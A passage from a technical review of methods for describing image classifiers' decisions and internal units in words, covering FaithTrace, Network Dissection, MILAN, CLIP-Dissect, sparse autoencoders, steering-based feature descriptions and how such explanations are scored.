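FaithTrace necessarily scores best here, because it picks the phrase with the highest influence and the table reports influence. Its 3.6% is the share of photographs for which none of the 130 phrases had a positive score. The other methods' figures are more informative. Text-To-Concept's best match would lower the logit in about two cases out of five, and TEXTER's use of the important units helps on this network. On one of the two transformers, TEXTER did worse than Text-To-Concept, with 62.5% negative against 48.7%.

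The strangest result is that 85.5% of the random phrases had a negative influence, even though language models wrote them as descriptions of the predicted class. The trade-off between dogs and snow may explain some of this. Another possible cause is that CLIP's text vectors lie some distance from its image vectors, so moving the features towards any text might move them away from those of normal photographs. Subtracting the average direction of all 130 phrases before scoring would show how much of the influence is specific to each phrase.

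Yamauchi and colleagues offer a second measure that is partly independent. They move the features by 1% to 32% of their length, both towards the phrase and away from it, and record the change in

q = σ(g_c − highest logit of any other class)

where σ squeezes the difference into a value between 0 and 1. The larger steps add little by themselves, because a ResNet-50's final layer is linear and the logit changes in exact proportion to the step. What is new is the comparison with other classes. A phrase like "feathers" might raise the logits of all birds equally, in which case q would hardly move.

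FaithTrace did best here too. Over six steps towards the ResNet-50's top phrase, the increases in q added up to 0.037 for FaithTrace and 0.012 for TEXTER. Over six steps away from it, the decreases added up to 0.055 and 0.026. The changes are small for every method, partly because q has little room to rise when the classifier is already confident. On photographs that the classifier got wrong, FaithTrace's sums were larger, at 0.159 and 0.198.

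This measure still uses the same direction v̂, so it can't show whether the direction matches its description. To test this, Yamauchi and colleagues generated pictures whose features lie far along v̂. The picture for "vibrant blue plumage" showed blue, feather-like structures, and the picture for "perched on rock" showed rocky textures. There are only a handful of these examples, but they are the most direct evidence that the words describe what the step changes.

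FaithTrace's most useful explanations concern backgrounds. Its top phrase was "glass aquarium" for a correctly labelled goldfish and "wetland habitat" for a jay that a network labelled "little blue heron". For the jay, the other methods gave "bird in motion" and "foraging behavior". The wetland explanation makes sense because most training photographs of little blue herons show wetlands. The next test is to repaint the background behind the jay and see whether the label changes.

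### Where the phrases and the map come from

TEXTER and FaithTrace each rank a list of 130 phrases, so they can only return a phrase that is on the list. GPT-3.5 writes 100 of the phrases from the class name alone, and a vision-language model writes the other 30 from the class name and the photograph. The instructions cover parts of the object as well as its surroundings, so a list for "dog sled" would probably include snow. But as with DiffEx's list, an arbitrary dependence like the one on the left lane would probably be missing. Because every phrase is one that a language model associates with the class, the top-ranked phrase will usually sound plausible even if none of the 130 is right.

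The lists also contain phrases that can't describe a picture. Text-To-Concept's explanation for an American bullfrog was "distinctive ribbit sound". CLIP embeds this phrase like any other, presumably near images of frogs.

The map causes a subtler problem, because its training relies on correlations such as the one between sleds and snow. If a classifier has a feature for snow but none for sleds, minimising the squared error will produce a W that predicts the sled part of CLIP's vector from the snow feature. The phrase "a wooden sled" then corresponds to a direction that increases the snow feature, and it gets a high influence if snow raises the logit. FaithTrace would calculate the direction's effect on the logit exactly but give the direction the wrong name. Training the map on pictures in which sleds and snow appear independently should reduce this problem.

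A map to a shorter list of numbers also has to discard some information. If W sends a change in the classifier's features to zero, every similarity stays the same, so no phrase can describe that change, however strongly it affects the logit.

### Text that accompanies a prediction

Some systems put text next to a prediction without claiming that it describes the cause. *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026) presents one called FLUENT, which selects from rules that experts have written. Under one rule, a green metallic sweat bee has a green head and thorax and pollen on its hind legs, but no fuzzy body and no dense hair on its hind legs. Separate predictors estimate which of these traits are present. FLUENT then picks the rule that best fits both the traits and the classifier's label, allowing for how often each predictor is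 wrong. It also highlights the traits in the picture and shows photographs of other bees for the traits that should be absent.

Mirhaji and colleagues state that the rule is "not a reconstruction of the classifier's internal decision process". It may be a good way to teach someone to identify bees, but it can disagree with the label. On bee photographs, the selected rule was correct between 43.8% and 98.2% of the time, depending on which of 12 pretrained networks supplied the features, and for all 12 the classifier's label was correct more often. With one network, the label was 99.7% accurate and the rule 85.8%, so for at least 13.9% of the pictures a correct label came with a rule for a different kind of bee. The average confidence in the rules was 0.967, too high to indicate this problem.

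Multimodal chat models don't need a separate explainer, since they can both name the class and give a reason. Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, gave four such models a few labelled pictures and one new picture to classify. The models answered with the label alone, or with a label and an explanation in one of four formats, from ordinary sentences to formal logic. Average accuracy fell from 93.8% with no explanation to 90.1% with formal logic.

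The title overstates this result. Most of the drop comes from one small model, Qwen3 VL 8B, which fell from 95.1% to 83.0%, while one of the other three improved slightly. Asking for an explanation in ordinary sentences barely changed the average. At least for these models, the difficulty seems to be writing formal logic.

A correct label also didn't guarantee a correct explanation. In one case, a model identified a flower but gave the wrong number of petals. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues graded the explanations with a version of GPT-5 mini, which was given the new picture, the possible classes and the model's answer. Explanations that named features separating the chosen class from the alternatives tended to come with correct labels (the correlation was 0.30 to 0.35 for the three less formal formats). This correlation would be expected even if the explanations had nothing to do with how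 the model decided, because it's hard to name features that distinguish a picture's class when the class is wrong. The grader had no information about the model's internal computation, so its marks reflect only the text and the picture.

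## How are the units inside a network described in words?

Unlike a class output, which has a class name, a unit deeper in the network has only a number. Yamauchi and colleagues avoided naming units by generating a picture that activates several at once, but an auditor who wants a description of the whole classifier usually has to name them one by one. The standard procedure is to collect the images that activate a unit most, mark where in each image it is active, and name what the marked regions share. If the regions show snow under dogs, on a roof and between trees, the unit is named "snow". Most methods since 2017 follow this procedure in some form and differ mainly in where the words come from.

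### Labels from a fixed list

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) took its words from existing labels. It combined several image collections in which annotators had outlined objects, parts and materials, or labelled whole images by texture or scene. A program labelled every pixel with one of 11 colour names. The combined dataset, Broden, covers nearly 1,200 concepts.

For each unit, they chose a threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images. They enlarged the unit's activation map to the size of the image, marked everything above the threshold, and compared the marked region with each concept's outline:

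IoU = pixels in both regions / pixels in either region

Both counts are sums over the images, and IoU (intersection over union) is 1 for a perfect match. A unit is a detector for a concept if its IoU with that concept exceeds 0.04, and the concept with the highest IoU becomes its label.

A threshold of 0.04 is stricter than it sounds, because a unit marks only about 0.5% of positions. If a concept covers 5% of the pixels, a unit whose marked positions all fall within it still scores only 0.5/5 = 0.1. No unit can therefore pass as a detector for a colour that covers more than about an eighth of all pixels, even if every position it marks has that colour.

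Mechanical Turk workers judged Network Dissection's labels for units in AlexNet, an early network, trained here to recognise places. Among units that people could name, the workers accepted 71% of its labels in the last convolutional layer, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. Network Dissection did worse there because its dataset, Broden, has too few words for simple colours and textures. For one unit in a layer between these, a person had written "horizontal lines" and Network Dissection returned "crosswalk". Both labels may fit the images that activate the unit most strongly, but only "horizontal lines" suggests that the unit would also respond to a picture of window blinds.

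Bau and colleagues also tested whether it makes sense to name single units. A layer with 256 units describes each position in an image with 256 numbers, which define a point in a space with one axis per unit. Rotating the axes produces 256 new units, each a mixture of the old ones, and loses no information. If the next layer reverses the rotation, the network gives the same answers. Yet a random rotation reduced the number of distinct concepts with a detector by 80%. Training had apparently aligned many units with things that people have words for. They compared the original axes only with random ones, so other directions may be easier to name.

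### Free descriptions

A fixed list limits descriptions to the words on it. In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) replaced the list with a text generator, MILAN, which Wojciechowski and colleagues later used to caption units. For each of about 20,000 units from seven networks, they showed three people the 15 images that activated it most, with the active regions marked, and asked them to describe what the regions had in common.

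A captioning model trained on these descriptions estimates p(d | E), the probability that a person would describe the set of regions E with the words d. A separate language model estimates p(d), the probability that a person would use those words for any unit at all. MILAN chooses the description that maximises

log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

Without the second term, vague descriptions would often score highest, because a word like "animals" fits many sets of pictures. Suppose the captioning model gives "animals" a probability of 1% and "dog faces" 0.8%, but people use "animals" 50 times as often. Hernandez and colleagues set λ to 0.2, which favors the rarer phrase by a factor of 50^0.2, or about 2.2. "Dog faces" therefore scores higher, and would do so with any probability at least about half that of "animals".

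Setting λ to 1 would multiply it by 50, but the text then becomes clumsy because the formula also penalises common words like "the". MILAN also applies the formula only to the 50 descriptions that remain at the end of its search of the captioning model, so a phrase can't be chosen for its rarity alone.

For four networks with no descriptions in the training data, the subtraction made MILAN's descriptions more similar to those people wrote, though for one network the similarity rose only from 0.30 to 0.31. These people saw the same 15 images as MILAN, so the agreement shows that MILAN describes those images as a person would. Images outside the 15 could still activate a unit for other reasons.

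Some of MILAN's errors are simple misidentifications, such as "noodle dishes" for brass instruments. In another case, the marked regions showed the crowd at sports events, but MILAN wrote "athletes", describing what surrounded the regions instead of the regions themselves.

Free descriptions also let researchers search a network for units that respond to a particular thing. Hernandez and colleagues searched the unit descriptions of 12 networks trained on a version of ImageNet with blurred faces for words such as "face" and "nose", then checked the units by eye. They found that these networks still had 142 units that respond to human faces, compared with 213 in networks trained on the ordinary photographs.

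### Matching words to activations

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) labels units without human descriptions of them. It uses CLIP to measure how well each of 20,000 common English words fits each picture in a large set, which gives a table with a row per picture and a column per word. It then runs the same pictures through the network and records a unit's average activation on each. The word whose column best matches those activations becomes the unit's label.

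The choice of measure for "best matches" matters enormously. In one test, the method had to assign the final-layer units of a ResNet-50 to the 1,000 class names. Comparing all the activations by cosine similarity gave the right name for 15.9% of units, while the measure that Oikarinen and Weng settled on gave it for 95.0%. The score of a word t is

sum over pictures x of log[1 + q(x)(p(t | x) − 1)] − log p(t)

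Here p(t | x) is the probability that CLIP assigns the word to the picture, and q(x) is the assumed chance that the picture belongs to the unit's set. For the unit's 100 top pictures, q falls from 0.998 to 0.97. For all other pictures q is zero, so they add log 1 = 0. The last term, p(t), measures how well the word fits the top pictures of the layer's units in general. As in MILAN, subtracting it lowers the score of words that would suit almost any unit.

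CLIP-Dissect labelled five layers of a ResNet-50 in under four minutes, compared with 55 minutes for MILAN and over four hours for Network Dissection. In a separate check of 500 randomly chosen units, its descriptions were a good match for 65.5%. That figure is more informative than the 95%, because the 95%, like UNBOX's similarity scores, measures how well a description matches the class name, even if the output responds to something else.

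Oikarinen and Weng also found that CLIP-Dissect can label a unit correctly without pictures of the thing it responds to. Using only CIFAR-100, a collection of small images with no birds or dogs, it gave the correct species for 22 of 59 bird outputs and the correct breed for 46 of 118 dog outputs. It identified two heron outputs from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs, presumably because the network and CLIP both scored the same pictures as slightly heron-like. This is useful when suitable photographs are scarce, but a reader can't easily check such a label against the top pictures, since they show something else.

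### When a unit responds to several things

The recipe assumes that the top images have one thing in common. Hernandez and colleagues found a unit that responds to dog faces and cupcakes, and MILAN's description left out the cupcakes. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of units that respond to both cellphones and rulers. Researchers call such units polysemantic.

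One common explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more patterns than it has units by using a combination of units for each pattern. For example, a layer with two units could represent three patterns this way.

| Pattern | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Phone | 1 | 0 |
| Parrot | 0 | 1 |
| Ruler | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Unit A responds to both phones and rulers, so no single word describes it. This overlap can cause errors only when patterns occur together, because a faint phone and a faint parrot in the same image produce the same response as a ruler. Most images contain very few of the patterns a network can recognise, so this is rarely a problem.

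The directions in the table have simple names even though the units don't. A sparse autoencoder, the tool that Yamauchi and colleagues added to TEXTER, tries to find such directions. It converts a layer's activations v into a longer list a, then tries to rebuild v from that list:

a = σ(W(v − b)) and v̂ = Da + b

where σ typically sets negative numbers to zero. Training adjusts W, D and b to minimise

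‖v − v̂‖² + μ · (sum of the entries of a)

The first part rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most entries at zero. Each entry is a sparse feature, and the column dᵢ of D is its direction in the original layer. In the example, the activations (0.7, 0.7) could come from one unit of "ruler", which adds 1 to the sum, or from 0.7 of "phone" plus 0.7 of "parrot", which adds 1.4, so the penalty favours "ruler". Many versions drop the penalty and keep only the K largest entries.

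Pach and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on CLIP's image encoder and measured how similar the images that activate each feature are to one another. Even when the autoencoder had no more features than the original layer had units, about 90% of the features scored better than the original units. So the improvement comes partly from sparsity itself, not only from having more features.

The cleaner features capture only part of the variation in CLIP's activations. With at most about 20 active features per image, the autoencoder reproduced 66.8% of it, compared with 31.3% with one and 74.9% with 50. An auditor who described every feature correctly would still miss about a third of what the layer represents, and that third might matter for some class.

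The training objective doesn't measure whether people can understand the features. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, point out that having a long list of features, with few active at once and nearly perpendicular directions, doesn't guarantee that anyone can understand them. In vision-language models, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, found that most features are hard to interpret, have little effect when adjusted, or both. Concepts that users wanted were often missing.

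A sparse autoencoder also produces many more features to name. To handle them, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models*, automated the standard method. They gave a large vision-language model the images that activate each feature most strongly, along with the active regions, and had it describe what they share.

### Describing a blank image

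A vision-language model allows another approach because its language model already turns the vision encoder's activations into text. Pach and colleagues gave one such model, LLaVA, a white image and asked for a short love poem. As they raised the value of a feature for pencils, the poem took on the attributes of pencils and eventually was only about pencils.

Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, turned this effect into a way of naming features. The vision encoder first processes a white image. Let hⱼ be its activations at position j in some layer. At every position, Ferrando and colleagues add the direction of the feature they want to name:

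hⱼ ← hⱼ + α dᵢ

where α sets the strength. The remaining layers run as usual, and the language model receives the result with an instruction to describe the highlighted element in one sentence. Adding a direction in this way is called steering. The white image has no content of its own, so if the description mentions branches, they must come from the added direction or from the language model's own habits.

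Naming a feature this way takes a single run of the model and no search through photographs, but the method as a whole still needs data. Each sparse autoencoder has 8,192 features and was trained on ImageNet's training pictures, and the researchers chose α using 500 of the features.

They compared steering with the standard recipe, which gives the same language model the top five images with everything outside the active regions masked. They also combined the two by adding the feature's direction while the model processed the top images. To test a description, they had a diffusion model draw pictures from it. They then measured AUROC, the probability that such a picture activates the feature more than a randomly chosen ImageNet photograph does, which would be 0.5 by chance. The table shows results for Google's Gemma 3 and InternVL3-14B.

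| Source of the description | Gemma 3, middle layer | Gemma 3, later layer | InternVL3, middle layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 0.675 | 0.773 | 0.655 |
| Top images, masked | 0.723 | 0.782 | 0.768 |
| Both | 0.788 | 0.810 | 0.823 |

Steering alone did worst in all three cases, but in Gemma 3's later layer it did nearly as well as the top images. Activations there may be closer to the form the language model normally receives. Combining the two did best in every case, which suggests that the direction carries information the language model doesn't get from five images.

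A control on 1,000 features supports this. When Ferrando and colleagues added random directions of the same length, or the directions of other features, AUROC fell from 0.691 to about 0.44, so the instructions alone can't account for the result.

Steering also improved with the size of the language model. Gemma 3 scored higher on both AUROC and average activation with 12 billion parameters than with 4 billion, and higher still with 27 billion. Everything else stayed the same, so the gain came from the step that puts the direction into words.

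However, when given the white image with no direction added, the largest model described a bird in flight, while the two smaller models correctly described a blank space. If a steered description mentions a bird, it is therefore worth checking whether other features also produce one.

Steering is a causal intervention that changes the language model's text. It shows how the language model interprets a direction, which could differ from what activates the feature in photographs. Adding the direction at every position also creates a state that no photograph would produce, such as a wheel everywhere at once. The test with generated pictures is therefore necessary, because it goes from the words back to the feature.

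Some of the most interesting descriptions were of patterns that aren't objects. For example, steering produced descriptions of one feature as a blurred background that gives a sense of depth and of another as long, converging lines. Many features still lack a good description. Ferrando and colleagues picked the best of the three descriptions for each of 7,690 features, and about 5,000 remained after they discarded the ones that scored poorly.

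### The bird instead of the branch

For one feature, the description based on top images was "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms". The description based on steering was of a dense cluster of thin branches with dark berries, and combining the two methods gave a description of a flowering branch. The feature apparently responds to branches, but the top photographs show birds sitting on them, and the language model wrote about the birds. Ferrando and colleagues call this contextual bias. MILAN made the same kind of error when it labeled a crowd "athletes".

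Researchers took the 300 features for which the descriptions from steering and from top images differed most in how well they matched the active regions. Gemma 3 sorted the descriptions into background, animal and other. The researchers then counted the features that steering described as background and another method described as an animal.

| Another method's input | Gemma 3 | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|
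| Top images with heatmaps | 125 | 125 |
| Top images with heatmaps, plus steering | 116 | 117 |
| Top images with masks | 23 | 19 |
| Top images with masks, plus steering | 12 | 13 |

These counts don't measure how common the bias is among all features, because the 300 are the ones on which the methods disagreed most. Steering's own count is zero by definition. Ferrando and colleagues mistakenly give the 125 features for Gemma 3 as 47.7%, but 125 of 300 is 41.7%, the figure they give for the same count in InternVL3. A share of 47.7% would require 143 features.

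The choice between masks and heatmaps makes far more difference than steering does. If a feature responds to the branch a bird is sitting on, a heatmap highlights the branch but leaves the bird in view, while a mask hides the bird. Yet for Gemma 3's middle layer, descriptions from heatmaps had a higher AUROC (0.791) than those from masks (0.723). One possible reason is that the test doesn't penalize contextual bias. A diffusion model asked for a bird on a branch also draws the branch, so the picture activates the feature and the wrong description passes.

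Comparing a unit's description from top images with its description from steering gives some protection against inaccurate descriptions. Ferrando and colleagues found that the more closely the two agreed, the better the description from top images tended to score on generated pictures. For a snow feature, an auditor might get "dogs in winter" from top images and "a white, granular surface" from steering, and the disagreement would be a reason to test both.

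### From a unit's name to a class decision

An auditor can learn from a correct name what activates a unit, but not how the unit affects a class's score. In the final layer, the same "snow" unit might have a positive weight towards "dog sled", a negative weight towards "lion" and zero weight towards "teapot".

Sparse features have weights too. If an autoencoder rebuilds the final features z as the sum of aᵢdᵢ plus b, and w is the weight vector of a class, then the logit (leaving out the class's constant term) is

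w · z = w · b + Σᵢ aᵢ (w · dᵢ) + w · (z − ẑ)

The product w · dᵢ is the weight of feature i towards the class. The last term is the part of the logit that comes from what the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, and no feature description covers it. An auditor can calculate this term for every photograph, and should distrust the list of features if the term is large.

Oikarinen and Weng found that the units that matter for a class have, to some extent, names that resemble the class name. Over all two million final-layer weights of a ResNet-50, the correlation between a weight and the similarity of the unit's and class's names was 0.12. Among the 50,000 highest weights, it was 0.26. They considered this link surprisingly strong, given that each class has 2,048 incoming weights. But a correlation of 0.26 accounts for only about 7% of the variation, so the names are a poor guide to the weights.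 Auditors are often looking for the exceptions, where a high weight connects dissimilar names, such as a unit named "snow" and the class "dog sled".

A unit in an earlier layer has no single weight towards a class, because its effect passes through all the layers that follow. Researchers can instead switch the unit off and see what changes. Hernandez and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on ten ImageNet classes, with the correct class name written in the corner of half the pictures. The network was 69.9% accurate on test pictures without misleading text, but 58.8% accurate on those with a random class name in the corner. MILAN's descriptions mentioned text, words or letters for 300 of the 1,024 units they examined.

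The researchers ranked these 300 units by how much accuracy on ordinary pictures fell when they removed each one, and then removed the least important first. Removing just 13 raised accuracy on the misleading pictures by 4.9 percentage points. They had used the misleading pictures to decide when to stop, and when they didn't, the gain was 3.1 points. The gain was less than one point when they ranked all units in the same way, instead of only those whose descriptions suggested they might respond to text.

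### Ordinary classifiers

The encoders in Gemma 3 and InternVL3 supply a language model with visual information and don't choose from a list of classes. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet has no language model attached to describe the steered image. A map could be trained from its features to a language model's input, but it could learn to translate snow into "sled", just as the maps to CLIP can. Gemma 3's encoder stayed fixed while the language model was trained, but it is still an easier case because it is a version of SigLIP, which had already learned to match pictures with text.

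The intervention works on any classifier. Adding α dᵢ to the final features changes a class's logit by exactly α(w · dᵢ). In earlier layers, one can run the rest of the network and measure the change. This gives a feature's effect on every class without naming the feature.

An auditor still needs images to name a unit in an ordinary classifier. LINE, the loop in which a language model proposes concepts and an image generator draws them, works on ordinary ResNets and needs only the unit's activations. Zaigrajew and colleagues report that on average about a quarter of its labels were concepts missing from the predefined vocabularies. For one unit, it moved from "pool table" to "weightlifting", which activated the unit more strongly. LINE also keeps the score of every concept it has tried, so high scores can show that a unit responds to two unrelated concepts, such as phones and rulers.

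Contextual bias probably affects ordinary classifiers too, because it comes from things that appear together in photographs. Masking the inactive regions is an easy precaution, but in a convolutional network a unit's activation at each position can depend on a large part of the image. Hernandez and colleagues describe a unit that is active on grass near animals and inactive on grass without them. Masking would hide the animals and leave only grass visible in the unit's top images.

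## How can an explanation be scored when nobody knows the right answer?

If one method labels a unit "pool table" and another labels it "weightlifting", an auditor can't look up which label is right. Planted dependencies avoid this problem, but only in models researchers built for the purpose. FaithTrace's influence scores depend on a map that may misname a direction. The most common alternative is to treat the description as a prediction. If a unit responds to snow, new pictures of snow should activate it more than other pictures do. An image generator can make test pictures for almost any description.

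A description has to be tested on new pictures because it nearly always fits the images it came from. "Dogs in winter" accurately summarizes photographs of huskies, whatever the unit responds to in them. Testing the description on new pictures can at least show that it is wrong.

### CoSy

*CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer et al., 2024) turned this idea into a general test for descriptions of units. An image generator, usually Stable Diffusion XL, draws a set of pictures, typically 50, from the description. The network then processes these pictures and a control set of ordinary photographs, usually the validation split of the dataset it was trained on. CoSy averages the unit's activation over all positions in each picture and compares the two sets using two scores.

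The first score, AUC, considers every possible pair of one generated picture and one control photograph:

AUC = pairs in which the generated picture activates the unit more / all pairs

The score is 1 if every generated picture activates the unit more than every photograph does, and about 0.5 if the description has nothing to do with the unit. Ferrando and colleagues used the same score, which they called AUROC, to test their descriptions from steering.

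The second score is the mean activation difference, or MAD:

MAD = (average over generated pictures − average over control photographs) / standard deviation over control photographs

If the unit's activation averages 1 on the control photographs, with a standard deviation of 2, and 7 on the generated pictures, MAD is (7 − 1)/2 = 3. AUC depends only on the order of the activations, so it is 1 whenever every generated picture activates the unit more than every control photograph does, whether the gap is small or large. Zaigrajew and colleagues found that AUC often reaches 1, which is one reason LINE's search uses the average activation instead.

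Kopf and colleagues checked the method on 50 class outputs from each of four ImageNet classifiers, treating the class name as the correct description. The true names had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and random names had 0.44 to 0.49. For a ResNet-18, MAD was 6.46 for true names and −0.11 for random ones. The classifiers responded slightly more strongly to generated pictures than to real photographs of the same class, but the two sets of activations overlapped heavily.

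This shows that the procedure works, but the test is easy because a random ImageNet class is rarely close to the right one. The result doesn't show whether CoSy can tell a good description from a nearly good one. The test also can't reveal a misleading class name, because the generator will draw snow under a dog sled even if the output responds only to the snow.

Kopf and colleagues then compared three methods on units whose correct descriptions nobody knows. In the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, MILAN's descriptions had an average AUC of 0.44, CLIP-Dissect's 0.95 and INVERT's 0.96. INVERT picks the dataset label with the highest AUC for the unit, so it has an advantage on this measure. MILAN scored no higher than 0.65 on any of the six networks tested.

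MILAN may score low because its descriptions are wrong or because the generator can't draw them. It often writes phrases like "white areas" or "similar patterns", which describe marked regions and make poor prompts for a whole picture. Kopf and colleagues acknowledge this but respond that an explanation should be understandable in the first place. However, people can easily understand "white areas", and for a unit that responds to snow the phrase would be partly right. Scores were also lower for units in earlier layers, which tend to respond to simple patterns, and here too it's hard to tell whether the descriptions are bad or just hard to draw.

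### Ten pictures that should score high and ten that should not

CoSy's control photographs are unrelated to the description, which makes them unsuitable for some questions. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a pedestrian detector relies on crosswalks. Any working detector will score pictures of "a pedestrian on a crosswalk" higher than random photographs, whether or not it uses the crosswalk, so the controls need to be pictures of pedestrians away from crosswalks.

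Li and colleagues evaluated SAIA with a predictiveness score. To test a description, they generated ten pictures that the model should score high according to the description and ten that it should score low. They used a threshold to divide the model's actual scores into high and low, and the predictiveness score is the share of the twenty pictures that matched the prediction. For the pedestrian detector, the pictures expected to score low could show people on pavements or in parks.

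With only 20 pictures, the score for a single description is rough. A description that predicts no better than a coin toss will score 70% or more about 6% of the time. The score also depends on the threshold. If a model gives a bench 0.8 on a beach and 0.4 elsewhere, a threshold of 0.5 separates the two sets perfectly, while a threshold of 0.3 counts every picture as "high", so the description scores 50%.

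### DEXTER's cue test

Carnemolla and colleagues applied the same idea to DEXTER's reports on whole classes, to check whether the language model had invented the patterns it described. For each of the 30 ImageNet classes in their comparison of prompts, GPT-4o mini extracted up to five visual phrases from the report. Stable Diffusion generated 100 pictures from the plain prompt "a picture of a [class]" and 100 from the same prompt with the report's cue added. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 then classified all of them.

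The average share of pictures that the classifier assigned to the target class rose from 64.73% to 81.06%. The 95% confidence interval for the increase is 7.4 to 25.2 percentage points. The share rose in 20 classes, stayed the same in seven and fell in three ("rifle" by 17 points, "bubble" by 5 and "tank" by 1).

Carnemolla and colleagues conclude that the cue was beneficial or neutral in 27 of the 30 classes. The seven unchanged classes are no evidence for the reports, because they were already at 100% with the plain prompt. But of the 21 classes that started below 100%, 20 rose, which is very unlikely to be chance.

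It is less clear what the increase means. Carnemolla and colleagues describe the addition as the single most important cue, but most of the prompts they list contain several phrases. The share for "balance beam" rose from 0% to 27% when the prompt included athletic attire, physical activities, indoor training environments, group dynamics and artistic performances. We can't tell from that result which of the five phrases helped. It isn't surprising that they helped as a group, since they come from captions of pictures the classifier had already accepted.

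The larger problem is that a cue in the prompt may help the generator draw the object rather than help the classifier recognise it. The classifier labelled none of the pictures generated from "a picture of a puck" as "puck", but it gave 79% that label when the prompt also mentioned ice hockey gameplay and player confrontations. The classifier may well rely on players and ice. But mentioning ice hockey may instead have helped the generator draw a recognisable puck, since Puck is also a sprite in Shakespeare and a hockey puck is a plain black disc that is easy to draw badly. In that case, the share would have risen even if the classifier ignored everything except the disc.

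In the comparison of prompts, ChatGPT's descriptions did worse than the class name alone, which suggests that not just any extra detail helps. The cues from DEXTER's reports therefore contain something more useful than additional words, but they may help the generator, the classifier or both.

A decrease is just as ambiguous. The cue for "rifle" was people aiming, dressed in dark clothing, jackets and sunglasses. Carnemolla and colleagues treat the decrease for this cue as the one clear failure of a report. They may be right, but a generator that has to draw jackets and sunglasses might also draw the rifle smaller or leave it out.

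A control that keeps the object constant would show whether the classifier responds to the cue itself or only to the object the generator draws with it. For "puck", an auditor could take pictures in which a puck is clearly visible and use an editing program to replace the game around it with a plain background, much as GIFT's verification stage removes a concept from a picture. If the classifier's score for "puck" falls, the surroundings contributed to it. If the score doesn't change, the cue probably helped only by making the generator draw the puck. An auditor most needs to know whether the cue is enough without the object, and a second set of edits could test this by removing the puck and keeping the game. If the classifier still predicts "puck", the cue is enough. Repainting the background as another hockey game would show how much of any change comes from the editing itself.

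### Too broad and too narrow

A description can predict many responses correctly and still cover too much or too little. "Animal" is too broad for a unit that responds to dogs, and "poodle" is too narrow. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, examined which scores detect these errors. They put 19 existing evaluation methods into one framework, where each method compares a list of the unit's activations on every image with a list of how well the description fits each image. An evaluation is then defined by the formula that compares the lists, the images used, and who or what judges the fit.

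An explanation's score depends heavily on the formula used. For example, suppose 100 of 1,000 images show dogs, and a unit has an activation of 1 on every dog image and 0 on the rest. "Dog" fits 100 images, "animal" fits 300 (the dog images and 200 others), and "poodle" fits 20.

AUC is the fraction of pairs, each with one image that fits the description and one that doesn't, in which the fitting image scores higher, with ties counted as half. With "animal", one third of the fitting images are dogs, which score higher than every non-fitting image. The other two thirds tie with the non-fitting images at 0, so AUC is 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 0.67. With "poodle", the 20 poodles score higher than the 900 images without dogs and tie with the 80 dogs of other breeds, so AUC is (900 + 1/2 × 80)/980 = 0.96.

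The overlap is Network Dissection's IoU, counted in images instead of pixels. It is 100/300 for "animal" and 20/100 for "poodle".

| Description | AUC | Difference in average activation | Overlap | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| Poodle | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.20 | 0.43 |

AUC barely falls for "poodle", although the description misses 80% of the images that activate the unit. The difference in average activation (MAD without dividing by the standard deviation) has the same weakness. Overlap and correlation fall sharply for both wrong descriptions.

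Narrow descriptions get an even higher AUC when the pattern is rare. If the collection had 10,000 images and still only 100 dogs, the AUC for "poodle" would be 0.996, but the overlap would still be 0.20. This matters in practice because each ImageNet class makes up one in 1,000 validation photographs, and sparse autoencoder features are rarely active by design.

CoSy's setup makes the problem worse because it counts only the generated pictures as fitting the description and treats every control photograph as not fitting, including photographs of real dogs. In the example, generated dogs and generated poodles would all have an activation of 1, and CoSy would compare both sets with the same 1,000 photographs, so "dog" and "poodle" would get the same score. If the unit responded slightly more strongly to poodles than to other dogs, MAD would be higher for "poodle", the wrong description.

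### Two sanity checks

Oikarinen and colleagues turned the two kinds of error into tests that any formula should pass. Both start with a correct description of a unit. The Missing Labels test removes a random half of the images that fit the description, which imitates a description that is too narrow. The Extra Labels test adds an equal number of random images, which imitates one that is too broad. The score should fall in both cases. A formula passes a test if its score falls by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90% of units. Oikarinen and colleagues ran the tests on real units from vision and language models and on simulated units that match a concept perfectly.

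Recall is the share of the images activating the unit that fit the description. Precision is the share of the images fitting the description that activate the unit. The F1-score combines the two and is low if either is low. A reversed form of AUC measures whether images that activate the unit fit the description better than other images do.

| Result | Formulas |
|---|---|
| Fails Missing Labels, so tolerates narrow descriptions | Precision, CoSy's AUC, MAD, inverse balanced accuracy |
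| Fails Extra Labels, so tolerates broad descriptions | Recall, reversed AUC, balanced accuracy, correlation on mostly top-scoring images |
| Fails both | Accuracy, rank correlation |
| Borderline | The formula behind MILAN and CLIP-Dissect, reversed AUPRC |
| Passes both | Overlap, F1-score, correlation, cosine similarity, AUPRC |

AUPRC summarises precision and recall over all possible thresholds. Only five of the 18 formulas clearly pass. The name "AUC" can be confusing because its two forms fail opposite tests. Oikarinen and colleagues call CoSy's version "inverse AUC".

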